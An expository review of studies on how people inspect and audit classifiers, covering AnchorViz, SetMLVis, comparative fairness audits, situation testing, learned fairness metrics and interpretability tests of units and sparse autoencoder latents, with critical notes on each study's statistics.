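The user picks one or more cases as an example of some idea, and the software places this example, called an anchor, on the edge of a circle. Every other case appears inside the circle, closer to the anchors it resembles more. Chen, Suh and colleagues, in *AnchorViz*, give the position of case $i$ as

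$$\text{position}(i) = \sum_k \frac{s_k(i)}{\sum_j s_j(i)}\,\big(r\cos\theta_k,\; r\sin\theta_k\big),$$

where $s_k(i)$ is the similarity between the words in the case and the words in anchor $k$, $\theta_k$ is the angle at which the anchor sits, and $r$ is the radius of the circle.

In one example, a food blogger is building a classifier to find web pages with recipes. She makes an anchor from some restaurant menus, which the classifier should reject, and similar pages move towards it. Colours show the classifier's predictions, and among the menus she notices a few pages in the colour for "recipe". They turn out to be advertisements for catering. She labels them correctly and makes a second anchor from them to look for more.

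A page's position shows which anchor it resembles more, but not how strongly it resembles either. Suppose the menu anchor is at the right of the circle and the catering anchor at the top. A page with a similarity of 0.6 to menus and 0.2 to catering gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so it lies three quarters of the way to the right and one quarter of the way up. A page with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 gets the same weights and lies at the same spot, although it has little to do with either anchor.

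AnchorViz measures similarity by the words on the page, whereas a nearest-neighbour display uses the classifier's own embedding or features. This lets the blogger bring in a distinction that the classifier lacks. For example, a classifier with no feature for catering can't separate catering pages from recipes, and neighbours chosen by its own features would hide the problem.

### How many errors people found

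Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) report two user studies in a longer paper whose main title is also *AnchorViz*. In the first, 16 employees of a software company spent about 20 minutes looking for errors made by a classifier of cooking pages. The researchers had removed 25 of its 37 features so that it would have blind spots. It classified all its training pages correctly, but only 75.8% of test pages.

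Participants found 40.9 errors on average. The researchers compared the pages participants found with pages picked by algorithms. About a quarter of randomly sampled pages should be errors, since the classifier was wrong on 25.5% of the 3,691 unlabelled pages. Uncertainty sampling picks the pages whose scores are closest to the threshold, and 47.8% of its picks were errors. Fifteen of the 16 participants had a higher error rate among the pages they found than any of the algorithms did, and the remaining participant's rate was 24%.

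The gap was more striking for feature-blindness errors, which the classifier still makes after training on the page with its correct label, because it lacks a feature for what matters. These made up 24.0% of all unlabelled pages but only 8.7% of those picked by uncertainty sampling. This makes sense, since a classifier is often confidently wrong about things it can't represent. Again, all but one participant did better than every algorithm.

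However, the comparison favours the participants. Their task was to label pages on which they disagreed with the classifier, so they had apparently read and judged the pages they were credited with finding, while the algorithms' picks had no such check. Someone who read random pages and kept only those that looked misclassified would also end up with far more than 25.5% errors.

Another measure avoids this problem. For each arrangement of anchors, the researchers automatically marked every page whose predicted label clashed with the true labels of the examples in the nearest anchors. For 12 of the 16 participants, the marked pages contained a higher share of errors than the collection as a whole. So the anchors drew attention to errors, although the marked pages included only about 13% of all errors.

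The errors people found also weren't the best training data. Suh and colleagues restored the missing features and retrained the classifier with the pages each participant had found. Every participant's pages improved accuracy on test pages more than uncertainty sampling did, but only three participants' pages improved it more than randomly chosen ones. Random pages cover the whole collection in proportion, while people who follow up one error tend to find many of the same kind. A developer may need anchors to discover what her classifier is missing, but labelling random pages might improve its accuracy just as much.

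Chen and colleagues originally planned to compare people's results with AnchorViz and with an uncertainty sampler. They dropped this plan after a pilot with four people, who needed a lot of time to learn the tool and the category. The second study in the longer paper came closer to this plan. Fourteen other employees each built two classifiers from scratch, one for messages about cars and one for messages about gun politics, with 20 minutes for each. They used AnchorViz for one topic and uncertainty sampling with a keyword search for the other. They also wrote lists of related words for the classifier to use as features.

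| Topic and interface | Messages labelled | Word lists written | Accuracy on test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, uncertainty sampling and search | 36.3 | 8.0 | 79% |
| Cars, AnchorViz | 25.3 | 9.3 | 79% |
| Guns, uncertainty sampling and search | 48.3 | 6.9 | 68% |
| Guns, AnchorViz | 27.0 | 7.1 | 69% |

People who used AnchorViz reached about the same accuracy as people who used the other interface, with fewer labels. That would be valuable if labelling were the most expensive part of the work, for example if a doctor had to do it. But everyone had 20 minutes, so AnchorViz saved no time. AnchorViz users labelled fewer messages because they spent longer arranging anchors. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether any of these differences could be due to chance, because the groups were small and the two interfaces differed in many ways.

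This version of AnchorViz also used word lists instead of example cases as anchors, and its circle showed only the 100 messages that the classifier was most unsure about. Both interfaces therefore relied partly on uncertainty sampling. The study compares two ways of going through uncertain messages, and provides little evidence about whether choosing example cases as anchors helps.

### Tests of tools that compare models

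Controlled tests are rare in this field. A review by He and colleagues covered 16 tools for comparing models and found a formal user study for only four. According to their table, another four had interviews with users, seven had only case studies, and one had no evaluation. Boxer had six case studies, all presented by its own developers, and Manifold had two case studies and ten interviews.

Like the demonstration of AdViCE, these case studies don't show how often other people would find the same faults, or how long they would take without the tool. According to *Boxer*, developers already write short scripts to pick out and count cases, so those scripts are the obvious baseline. None of the studies of AnchorViz, SetMLVis or the hospital tool used such scripts as a baseline.

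Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025) compared their tool, SetMLVis, with an established program, FiftyOne, in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*. Both tools work with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. FiftyOne overlays the boxes from different models. SetMLVis matches boxes that refer to the same object, then counts how many objects each combination of models detected together.

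To decide whether two boxes $P$ and $Q$ refer to the same object, SetMLVis divides the area they share by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}(P,Q) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap Q)}{\text{area}(P \cup Q)}.$$

In one worked example, boxes from two models match if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.3. If each box has an area of 100 and they share 50, the ratio is $50/150 \approx 0.33$, so they count as one detection. With a limit of 0.5, the models would seem to disagree. Users therefore have to choose the limit before they can learn how similar the models are.

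Eight computer science students did five tasks with each program and had five minutes per task. They worked with four models and six images, each with about 40 detections.

| Task | Correct with FiftyOne | Correct with SetMLVis |
|---|---|---|
| Say which two models share the most detections | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Find a car that two models detect and two miss | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find errors that only one model makes | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
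| Find a pattern in one model's false detections | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find three objects that all four models get wrong | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The students got 35 of 40 answers right with SetMLVis and 26 with FiftyOne, a difference that Panavas and colleagues report as significant (p = .004). In nine cases in the table, a student got a task right with SetMLVis and wrong with FiftyOne, and the reverse never happened. If the programs were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided result would be $2 \times (1/2)^9 \approx 0.004$, which matches the reported value. But this calculation assumes that the answers are independent, although they came from only eight people, and seven of the nine cases came from two tasks.

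The students also rated their workload, especially the mental demand, as lower with SetMLVis, but the statistics for this are less reliable. Panavas and colleagues describe a test on one average rating per student and program. With eight students, the test statistic can't exceed 36, but they report 1,279. They probably treated many ratings from the same student as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

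The baseline was also weak for the task with the lowest scores. FiftyOne doesn't count shared detections, so the students had to go through the images and keep a tally for every pair of models, which a short script could have done in seconds. The result is still good evidence that software should compute comparisons that people would otherwise have to hold in memory. It is weaker evidence for the chart of combinations that gives the tool its name, because nearly all the students relied mainly on a set of buttons for querying which models had detected an object. Many of them preferred FiftyOne for looking at a single model.

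Panavas and colleagues also suggest measuring the similarity of two models with the Jaccard index, which is the number of predictions the models share divided by the number of distinct predictions they make between them. In an example with photographs of dogs, two classifiers with the same average precision have a similarity of 0.82. If both models label every photograph once, they agree on about 90% of the photographs, yet Panavas and colleagues claim that they "rarely make the same predictions".

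When two classifiers are accurate, this index mostly reflects the cases they both get right. The overlap of their errors is more useful to a developer. Of the 210 photographs that at least one of bird classifiers A and B misclassifies, both misclassify 30, an overlap of only 0.14.

### Choosing a hospital model by its reasons

He and colleagues used the hospital tool to study whether people with medical knowledge could choose a good model by examining the reasons for its predictions. The tool's four models predict a number of hours, so they aren't classifiers. The 16 participants came from the medical field, and most were master's or early doctoral students. The researchers hid each model's overall accuracy from the participants.

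In one task, each participant picked a patient for whom two models had made similar errors, then compared the measurements that had most influenced each model. The models were a random forest and an LSTM, a neural network for data that change over time. Twelve participants preferred the LSTM, three preferred the random forest and one preferred neither. On the 40 patients in the tool, the random forest had the smaller error (5.86 compared with 8.02 on the study's percentage measure). On a set of 1,475 patients, the LSTM had the smaller error (4.10 compared with 8.11).

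Most participants chose the model that was better in the long run, even though the small sample favoured the other. This is encouraging, but the evidence is closer to one independent success than to twelve, because the participants may have shared a preference. Nine of them said they liked the LSTM because it highlighted important measurements. If medical people generally prefer models that use many familiar measurements, they will tend to agree with each other, and with only two models they have a 50% chance of agreeing on the better one by luck.

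Participants also ranked all four models for heart patients aged 66 to 70, of whom the tool contained only five. They ranked a decision tree lowest, but the random forest did slightly worse on 126 such patients. After correction for multiple tests, no two models differed significantly in the participants' rankings. He and colleagues acknowledge that people may look for plausible reasons that fit their beliefs instead of accurate ones.

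The study tested only one interface, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from that of medical knowledge. Giving half the participants a plain list of each model's most important measurements would have been a simple control.

### Comparing answers in free text

All these tools need a rule for when two models agree. Panavas and colleagues explicitly require one for their method, along with a common output format and identical test data. The rule is easy to define if a developer asks language models to pick a bird's species from a fixed list, and she can then compare them in Boxer like any other classifiers. It is harder to define if the models write a paragraph about the bird, because two answers may mean the same thing in different words or differ in one crucial detail.

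Tools for comparing language models therefore often show two answers side by side and ask for a preference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, users see answers from two unnamed models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. LLM Comparator, which Google researchers released in 2024, lines up two models' answers to many prompts, with ratings from another language model, so developers can look for the kinds of prompt on which one model tends to lose.

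Both the display and the response are comparative here, which is rare among tools for classifiers. But a vote, like any comparative response, doesn't show whether either answer is right. If both models call an Elegant Tern a Caspian Tern, the one that describes the bird more fluently may win.

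## Testing a classifier and its fairness with comparative judgements

An auditor usually tests a classifier against a set of cases with correct labels. But labels can be expensive, and experts may disagree about them, as the doctors did with plus disease. The auditor could instead show experts pairs of cases, ask which case in each pair should score higher, and count how often the classifier's scores match their answers.

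### Separation, with labels and with pairs

Many fairness audits check a condition called separation: among people with the same true label, the classifier's output does not depend on their protected group, such as their sex or race. In symbols,

$$C \perp A \mid Y,$$

where $C$ is the output, $A$ the group, $Y$ the true label, and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

Suppose a bank's classifier approves or refuses loans, and the true label records whether an applicant would repay. Separation then requires the classifier to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group and to refuse the same share of bad ones. Overall approval rates can still differ, since one group may contain more good borrowers. This classifier violates separation:

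| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 90% | 70% |
| Bad borrowers refused | 60% | 80% |

Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, define the same condition on pairs. Let $Y_{ij} = 1$ mean that applicant $i$ deserves a higher score than applicant $j$, and $C_{ij} = 1$ that the classifier gives $i$ the higher output. Comparative separation holds if

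$$P(C_{ij}=1 \mid Y_{ij}=1,\, A_i=a,\, A_j=b)$$

is the same for every combination of groups $a$ and $b$. When the classifier only approves or refuses, it agrees with the judge if it approves the better applicant and refuses the worse one. If it approves both, that is a tie and doesn't count as agreement. For two applicants drawn independently, the chance of agreement is therefore the product of two rates from the first table.

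| Better applicant | Worse applicant | Classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |
| Older | Younger | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| Younger | Older | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| Younger | Younger | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |

This also shows why the two conditions are equivalent for yes/no classifiers, as Xi and colleagues prove. The rows with an older worse applicant share the factor 0.6, so they can be equal only if the classifier approves good borrowers at the same rate in both groups. The same reasoning works for bad borrowers. (There are two degenerate exceptions. A classifier that approves every bad borrower makes all four products zero, whatever it does with good ones, and so does a classifier that refuses every good borrower, whatever it does with bad ones.)

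An auditor has to compare pairs within groups as well as across them. In this example the within-group rates are almost equal, at 54% and 56%, and the problem shows up only in the mixed pairs. But if the classifier were right about 90% of older applicants and 70% of younger ones, among both good and bad applicants, both kinds of mixed pair would give 63%, and the problem would show up only in the within-group rates of 81% and 49%. Xi and colleagues run a statistical test for each comparison, both at the 5% level, so a fair classifier fails at least one test about 9.75% of the time.

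### How many pairs an audit needs

If half the applicants are good borrowers, half of all random pairs contain two good or two bad ones. Xi and colleagues treat such pairs as unusable, because nobody can tell from the labels which applicant is better. They calculate that an audit using pairs needs about twice as many pairs as an audit using labelled cases needs cases, and simulations with invented classifiers support this. For three unfair classifiers, audits with 1,000 labelled cases detected the fairness violation in 48%, 79% and 79% of runs, and audits with 2,000 pairs detected it in 50%, 73% and 82%.

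Pairs therefore save work only if comparing two cases takes less than half as long as labelling one. The examiners in Benton and Gallacher's essay study took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and about 7 to mark one, so pairs would save almost no time. In the face-learning experiment, a comparison was less than a fifth quicker than a classification.

Xi and colleagues also used two datasets that are common in fairness research. Compas has records of 7,214 criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended, and German Credit has records of 1,000 borrowers. They trained a model on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, 1,000 times. They then repeated this with reweighing, a correction that weights the training cases so that each group has the same mix of labels.

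| Share of runs in which the test found a violation | Compas, race | German Credit, age | German Credit, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, labels | 100% | 84.4% | 52.3% |
| No correction, pairs | 100% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| After reweighing, labels | 64.2% | 22.3% | 13.5% |
| After reweighing, pairs | 45.5% | 32.5% | 35.0% |

They call the results of the two methods consistent. Both methods found fewer violations after reweighing, but for sex in German Credit, the pairs indicated a violation more than twice as often as the labels. This may be because the test half held only 500 borrowers, so each appeared in about four of the 1,000 pairs. The statistical test treats pairs as independent, but one misjudged borrower can count several times.

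### What a real judge would do

Xi and colleagues derived all the comparisons in these experiments from existing labels, and they list tests with people as future work. This matters because a person asked to compare two good borrowers would probably pick one, even though both have the same label.

Suppose a fair classifier approves 80% of good borrowers and refuses 80% of bad ones in both groups, and its errors don't depend on how good or bad a borrower is. It agrees with the judge on 64% of pairs with one good and one bad borrower. When both are good or both are bad, it approves the judge's choice and refuses the other 16% of the time. It would therefore agree with the judge on 40% of all pairs in a group with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers, but on 25% in a group with 90% good borrowers. The audit would wrongly label the classifier unfair because the two groups contain different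 proportions of good borrowers.

To prevent this, judges would have to skip every pair in which both applicants fall on the same side of the line. But they would first have to decide which side each applicant is on, and the comparisons were supposed to replace that category judgement.

The approach seems more natural for models that give scores, where almost every pair has an answer. Xi and colleagues tried it on 284 tasks from a software project, with a model that predicts how much effort each task needs. A bias correction nearly halved an existing measure of unfairness, from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of runs that violated comparative separation fell only from 33.4% to 31.3%. The researchers suggest that there was little bias to remove, or that the two conditions aren't equivalent for scores.

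Scores that rank borrowers fairly can still lead to decisions that violate separation once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose a model ranks the good borrowers in the order older, older, younger, older, younger, younger, and ranks all the bad ones below them. The model then agrees with the judge on every pair that contains a good and a bad borrower, whatever their groups. But if the bank approves only the top three, it approves two of the three older good borrowers and one of the three younger ones. If the same pattern held for thousands of applicants, the order would be fair but the decisions would violate separation. So an auditor has to test the decisions as well as the scores, and needs some labelled cases near the cut-off.

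### Comparisons that save labels

Comparisons can also reduce the number of labels an auditor needs. In active learning, a program chooses which cases an expert should label next. If cases lie along a line and the true label changes at one point, the program can find that point by repeatedly requesting a label for the middle case in the uncertain stretch. About 22 labels are then enough for a million cases.

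This fails as soon as cases vary in two respects. Imagine points on a circle, with a straight line as the boundary between the classes. The line might cut off any single point and leave all the others on one side, so in the worst case the program has to ask about nearly every point. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, add questions of the form "which of these two lies closer to the boundary?" An expert could answer by saying which of two good borrowers is less clearly good. With $n$ cases in the plane, their program repeats these steps:

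1. It picks 30 random cases from those it hasn't labelled, and the expert labels them.
2. With at most 30 comparisons, it finds the positive case closest to the boundary and the negative case closest to the boundary.
3. From the closest positive case, it draws a cone (in the plane, a wedge) wide enough to hold the other positive cases in the sample, and it does the same on the negative side.
4. It gives every case inside a cone the label of that cone.

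These inferred labels are always right if the expert's answers are. No other positive case in the sample is nearer to the boundary than the tip of the cone, so a line from the tip towards any of them never gets closer to the boundary. In each round, the program has at least an even chance of labelling half of the remaining cases, so the number of questions grows only with $\log n$. For a million cases, the program would need roughly 40 rounds of up to 60 questions, or about 2,400 answers.

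With three or more features, this guarantee fails in the worst case. Kane and colleagues show that someone can arrange $n$ points so that many different boundaries all put them in the same order of distance. Comparisons then give no information, and the expert has to answer a number of questions proportional to $n$. The saving returns under certain conditions:

- If no case lies very close to the boundary, about $d \log(\rho/\gamma)\log n$ questions are enough, up to smaller factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, $\rho$ the greatest length of any case's list of features, and $\gamma$ the gap between the boundary and the nearest case.
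- If a computer can write each case in $B$ bits, about $B \log n$ questions are enough.
- If the cases come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, awkward arrangements are extremely unlikely, as *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) proves.

These results are of little use for the bird photographs, because the embedding has 2,048 entries, and 2,048 times the logarithm of 5,794 is well over 5,794, the number of test photographs. They are more relevant to a loan model with a few features, provided a straight boundary separates good borrowers from bad ones.

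The program also depends on the comparisons people find hardest, because it has to find the case closest to the boundary among several that may be almost equally close. A wrong answer to one of these comparisons can tilt a cone across the boundary and mislabel everything on the far side. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the theory to experts who make mistakes.

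### Finding people who differ only in their group

Testing for separation requires true labels, but nobody knows whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Situation testing doesn't need those labels because it compares decisions about similar people. It began as a legal tool for proving discrimination, and *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes a version for classifiers.

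Suppose a woman whose loan the bank refused complains of discrimination. The auditor finds the $k$ women most similar to her in salary and account balance, and the $k$ most similar men. If the classifier refused a share $p_c$ of the women and $p_t$ of the men, the evidence of discrimination is the difference $\Delta p = p_c - p_t$. To allow for chance, the auditor calculates a lower limit for this difference,

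$$\Delta p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)}{k}},$$

and takes the complaint further if the limit is above zero. With 12 of 15 women refused and 6 of 15 men, the difference is 0.40 and the limit 0.13. With 9 men refused instead of 6, the limit falls to −0.07, and the difference could be chance. An auditor who tests everyone also risks false alarms, as a developer does when trying many groups in Boxer.

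Critics object to comparing a woman with men who match her on everything but sex, because discrimination may already have lowered her salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore use a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects the other attributes, to estimate what her finances would have been had she been a man. In their example, her salary rises from \$35,000 to \$50,796 and her balance roughly doubles. The auditor then looks for men similar to this imagined man.

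The researchers tested both methods on invented data for 5,000 applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank's rule used only salary and balance, but they had lowered both figures for women.

| | $k = 15$ | $k = 50$ | $k = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by ordinary situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| Women flagged by the counterfactual version | 288 | 342 | 534 |

The counterfactual version flagged all 55 women that the ordinary version had flagged with $k = 15$, and 233 more. The ordinary version did not flag those 233 because the classifier had refused 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar finances. But the classifier had refused only 5% of the men who resembled the women's imagined counterparts.

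The bank's rule gives a man and a woman with identical finances the same decision, so it is odd that ordinary testing flagged anyone. In those 55 cases, the matched men earned about \$1,800 more on average than the matched women and had slightly larger balances. For applicants close to the cut-off, these differences were evidently enough to change many decisions. The flags therefore seem to come from imperfect matching, and an auditor should check how well the groups match before drawing conclusions from $\Delta p$.

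The extra 233 cases depend on the causal model, which was correct here because the researchers had used it to create the data. In a real dispute nobody has the true equations, and Alvarez and Ruggieri describe the model as an agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the only correct one. The bank could also reply that a lower income makes repayment harder whatever caused it. The counterfactual test can't settle that argument, because it estimates what the woman's finances would have been without the disadvantage, not whether she would repay.

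### Asking people who is alike

Situation testing also needs a measure of similarity, and Alvarez and Ruggieri simply give every attribute the same weight. The choice matters even more for individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. Formally,

$$D\big(g(x_i),\, g(x_j)\big) \le l \cdot d(x_i, x_j)$$

for every pair of people, where $g$ is the classifier, $D$ measures how different its outputs are, $d$ measures how different the people are, and $l$ is a constant. If $l = 1$ and $d = 0.05$, the approval probabilities of two people may differ by at most five percentage points.

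Hardly anyone could write down $d$ for loan applicants, but people may be able to say whether applicant $i$ is more like $j$ or more like $k$. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, recover $d$ from such answers. They assume that

$$d(x_i,x_j) = \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^{\top} K\, (x_i-x_j)},$$

where the matrix $K$ states how much each difference, or combination of differences, counts. A judge says that $i$ is more like $k$ with probability

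$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d^2(x_i,x_j)-d^2(x_i,x_k))}}.$$

If the squared distances to $j$ and $k$ are 3 and 1, the judge picks $k$ 88% of the time. The program starts with a rough estimate of $K$ and adjusts it step by step to make the observed answers more probable.

In tests on invented and real data, Olson and colleagues trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated measure. The classifiers' fairness scores under the estimated and true measures differed by at most 0.6%. But a computer simulated all the answers, and for 120 invented people it answered half of all possible questions, or about 840,000. A human judge taking five seconds per question would need well over 1,000 hours. Liu and colleagues collected only 4,000 such answers for their butterflies and moths. Olson and colleagues call their method feasible, but they don't test how well it works with 4,000 answers.

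Even if people find comparisons easier to make, researchers may not find them easier to collect, as *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) points out. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) proposes the simpler task of asking which people are equally deserving, and its method needs answers for only a small sample of the training data.

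The bigger worry is that the measure inherits the judges' prejudices. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) assumes an honest judge who knows the task well and has no explicit biases. If real judges consistently see applicants from rich and poor neighbourhoods as very different, even when their finances match, the learned $d$ between such applicants will be large, and the inequality will allow the classifier to treat them very differently. A classifier with the same bias as the judges would therefore pass the audit. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* accepts that such judgements are subjective and noisy, and suggests combining many people's answers, but that won't remove a prejudice most of the judges share.

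### What affected people want to compare themselves with

People on the receiving end of a decision may want comparisons too. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 698 Americans each read one of six scenarios in which an AI system made a decision about someone, such as refusing a loan to a 67-year-old retiree. They then ranked six explanations of it:

- a complete list of the reasons
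- a counterfactual, such as the income that would have secured the loan
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite decision
- a contrast with the same person's earlier situation
- a similar case with the same decision, described briefly
- a similar case with the same decision, described in full

Overall, people rated the complete list highest on every measure, including trust and usefulness, and the brief similar case lowest. They found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete list, but still thought the list helped them most to understand the decision.

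People preferred different explanations in different situations. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a contrast with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete list. For a worrying medical result, a contrast with a healthier person also did about as well as the complete list.

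People with more education found the complete list more understandable, and those who felt less able to make sense of the decision found the brief similar case more useful, though both effects were small. In written comments, 13 people disliked comparisons of any kind and 14 disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. Some objected to any mention of age, sex or marital status, which they considered irrelevant or associated with profiling.

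The participants only imagined these decisions, and Ahn and colleagues measured how well they thought they understood them, not how well they actually did. A real refusal might change what people want to know. Still, the loan result suggests that refused applicants would want to know how they differ from people the bank approved. The comments suggest that some would rather not hear about other people, so a bank could offer the counterfactual first and show a successful applicant only if asked.

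## Measuring what people have understood: choosing between options or judging one

To find out whether people have understood a classifier, researchers have to set them a task with right and wrong answers. Comparing cases can look better or worse as a way to inspect a classifier depending on whether the task requires people to choose between options or judge one at a time.

### One explanation at a time, or four together

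Kim and colleagues used both kinds of task in *HIVE*. They tested four ways of explaining an image classifier, with 50 online workers in each study. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to prototypes, which are small patches from training images.

In one task, workers saw a photograph with a single prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The other was a forced choice of the correct prediction out of four, each with its own explanation. The researchers hid the names of the classes, so workers had to rely on the explanations. The results for birds were:

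| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation: right predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| One explanation: wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Four explanations: correct class chosen when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Four explanations: correct class chosen when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not reported | not reported |

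When workers saw only one explanation, they accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whatever the explanation method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But every worker saw explanations, so the figures can't establish that the explanations caused workers to accept wrong predictions. Some workers may have expected a computer to be right most of the time.

Workers cannot say yes to everything when they have to choose among four options. To compare the two tasks, we can measure how far workers got from the score expected by guessing (50% when judging one explanation, 25% when choosing among four) towards a perfect score. If the model were right on half the photographs, workers with GradCAM would score 52.6% when judging and 48.8% when choosing, which is 5% and 32% of the way to perfect. With BagNet, it is 18% in both tasks. GradCAM therefore looked much more useful in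 the choice task than in the judging task, while BagNet looked equally useful in both.

Almost all of GradCAM's advantage came from photographs that the model had classified correctly. Workers also had to say which of the four classes the model had predicted. When the model was right, they identified its prediction 69.2% of the time, about as often as they identified the correct class. When it was wrong, they identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. Seeing four heatmaps side by side apparently helped workers tell which class the model had predicted, which is also the correct class whenever the model is right. Having to choose one class kept workers from accepting everything, but it didn't help them notice when the model was wrong.

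The difference in results between the two tasks doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. Separate groups did the tasks, and the group that chose saw four explanations instead of one, so they had more information as well as a different question to answer.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched the photograph, although many prototype models don't process the classes separately. Workers may have scored poorly because the display left out part of the model's reasoning. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes, each with its source image, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. Pilot studies led Kim and colleagues to drop most of this for practical reasons.

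Scores on a choice task also depend on the wrong options. HIVE used classes that the model had ranked highly, so the explanations could look alike. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two sets of prototypes better matched a picture. One set came from classes that the picture strongly activated, and the other came from random classes. People chose the strongly activated set 73% of the time on ImageNet and less often on birds. These scores are hard to compare with HIVE's because a random class may be easy to rule out. If the picture shows a dog and one set of prototypes shows trucks, a person needs to know very little about the model to choose correctly.

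### Predicting what activates a unit

The same kind of test can show whether people understand a single unit, a small part of a network that computes a number, called its activation, from the picture. One unit in the bird model might have a high activation for orange bills, and another for grey water. Researchers show people some pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. People then see two new pictures and try to pick the one that activates the unit more.

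Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this test to check a popular kind of explanation, in which software generates synthetic pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible. These pictures often look like swirling patterns. People who studied them chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With only one synthetic picture to study, they chose correctly 65% of the time.

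The simple alternative was to show ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit. Both experts and lay people did significantly better with these, and were faster and more confident. The synthetic pictures were informative, but less so than the photographs, which are much easier to produce. Without the photographs as a baseline, 82% would have looked like a clear success for the synthetic pictures.

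In 2021, Roland Zimmermann, who had worked on that study, and other colleagues tried a harder version of the task. They covered different patches of the same picture and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. People had to work out which part of the picture mattered, and the example pictures helped only modestly.

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the method to compare whole networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They found that people did not understand single units any better in larger models, in models trained on more data, or in models with newer architectures and training methods. The study assumes that each unit represents something on its own. If a network spreads "orange bill" over hundreds of units, people could fail the test on every one of them even though the network represents orange bills clearly.

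### Spotting the odd one out

Partly for this reason, many researchers now study sparse autoencoders instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that rewrites a network's activations as a longer list in which nearly all entries are zero for any input. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one recognisable thing.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests this with an odd-one-out task for latents from a small language model. The judge, itself a language model, sees five passages. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. If the judge can pick out the intruder, the other four presumably have something in common. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

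The researchers divide the activating passages into ten bands by strength and test the judge on each band. A latent can have a clear meaning in its strongest examples and none in its weaker ones, so an inspector who sees only the strongest would think its meaning is more consistent than it is.

The intruder has to be chosen carefully, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows for a model of proteins. The judge sees five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long, with the strongly activating positions marked. An intruder doesn't activate the latent in the same way, so the judge might identify it by its marks. The researchers therefore replace those marks with a pattern from one of the latent's own stretches.

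The judge found the intruder in 34.3% of trials, about 18% of the way from chance to a perfect score. An unintended cue accounted for about three percentage points of the judge's score. On trials without the cue, a simple fixed rule scored 37.1%, higher than the judge. The rule doesn't use the latent's meaning, so a score above chance doesn't prove that the judge understood it.

In 5.8% of the 5,640 trials, the intruder also activated the latent somewhere, so the trial had no proper odd one out. Most of these trials involved latents that activate very often. One latent had this problem in 22 of its 24 trials. It failed the researchers' standard for interpretability when scored on all 24 trials, but passed when scored on the two unaffected trials, where the judge was right once. Two trials are far too few to judge a latent, because someone who guesses has a 36% chance of getting at least one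 right.

### Choosing correctly without knowing why

A person can do well on any of these tests and still be wrong about what the unit or latent represents. Suppose a unit in the bird model responds to grey sea. The strongly activating photographs show terns over water, and the weakly activating ones show sparrows on branches. The new pair is a gull over the sea and a finch in a tree. One person thinks the unit responds to sea, another to white birds, and a third to long wings, but all three choose the gull.

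They would keep agreeing until someone showed them a pair on which their ideas conflict, such as a sparrow in front of the sea and a tern on grass. Ordinary test photographs contain few such pairs, because white birds and the sea usually appear together. The tests are therefore weakest where an inspector most needs them, since a classifier often goes wrong by relying on something that usually accompanies the class.

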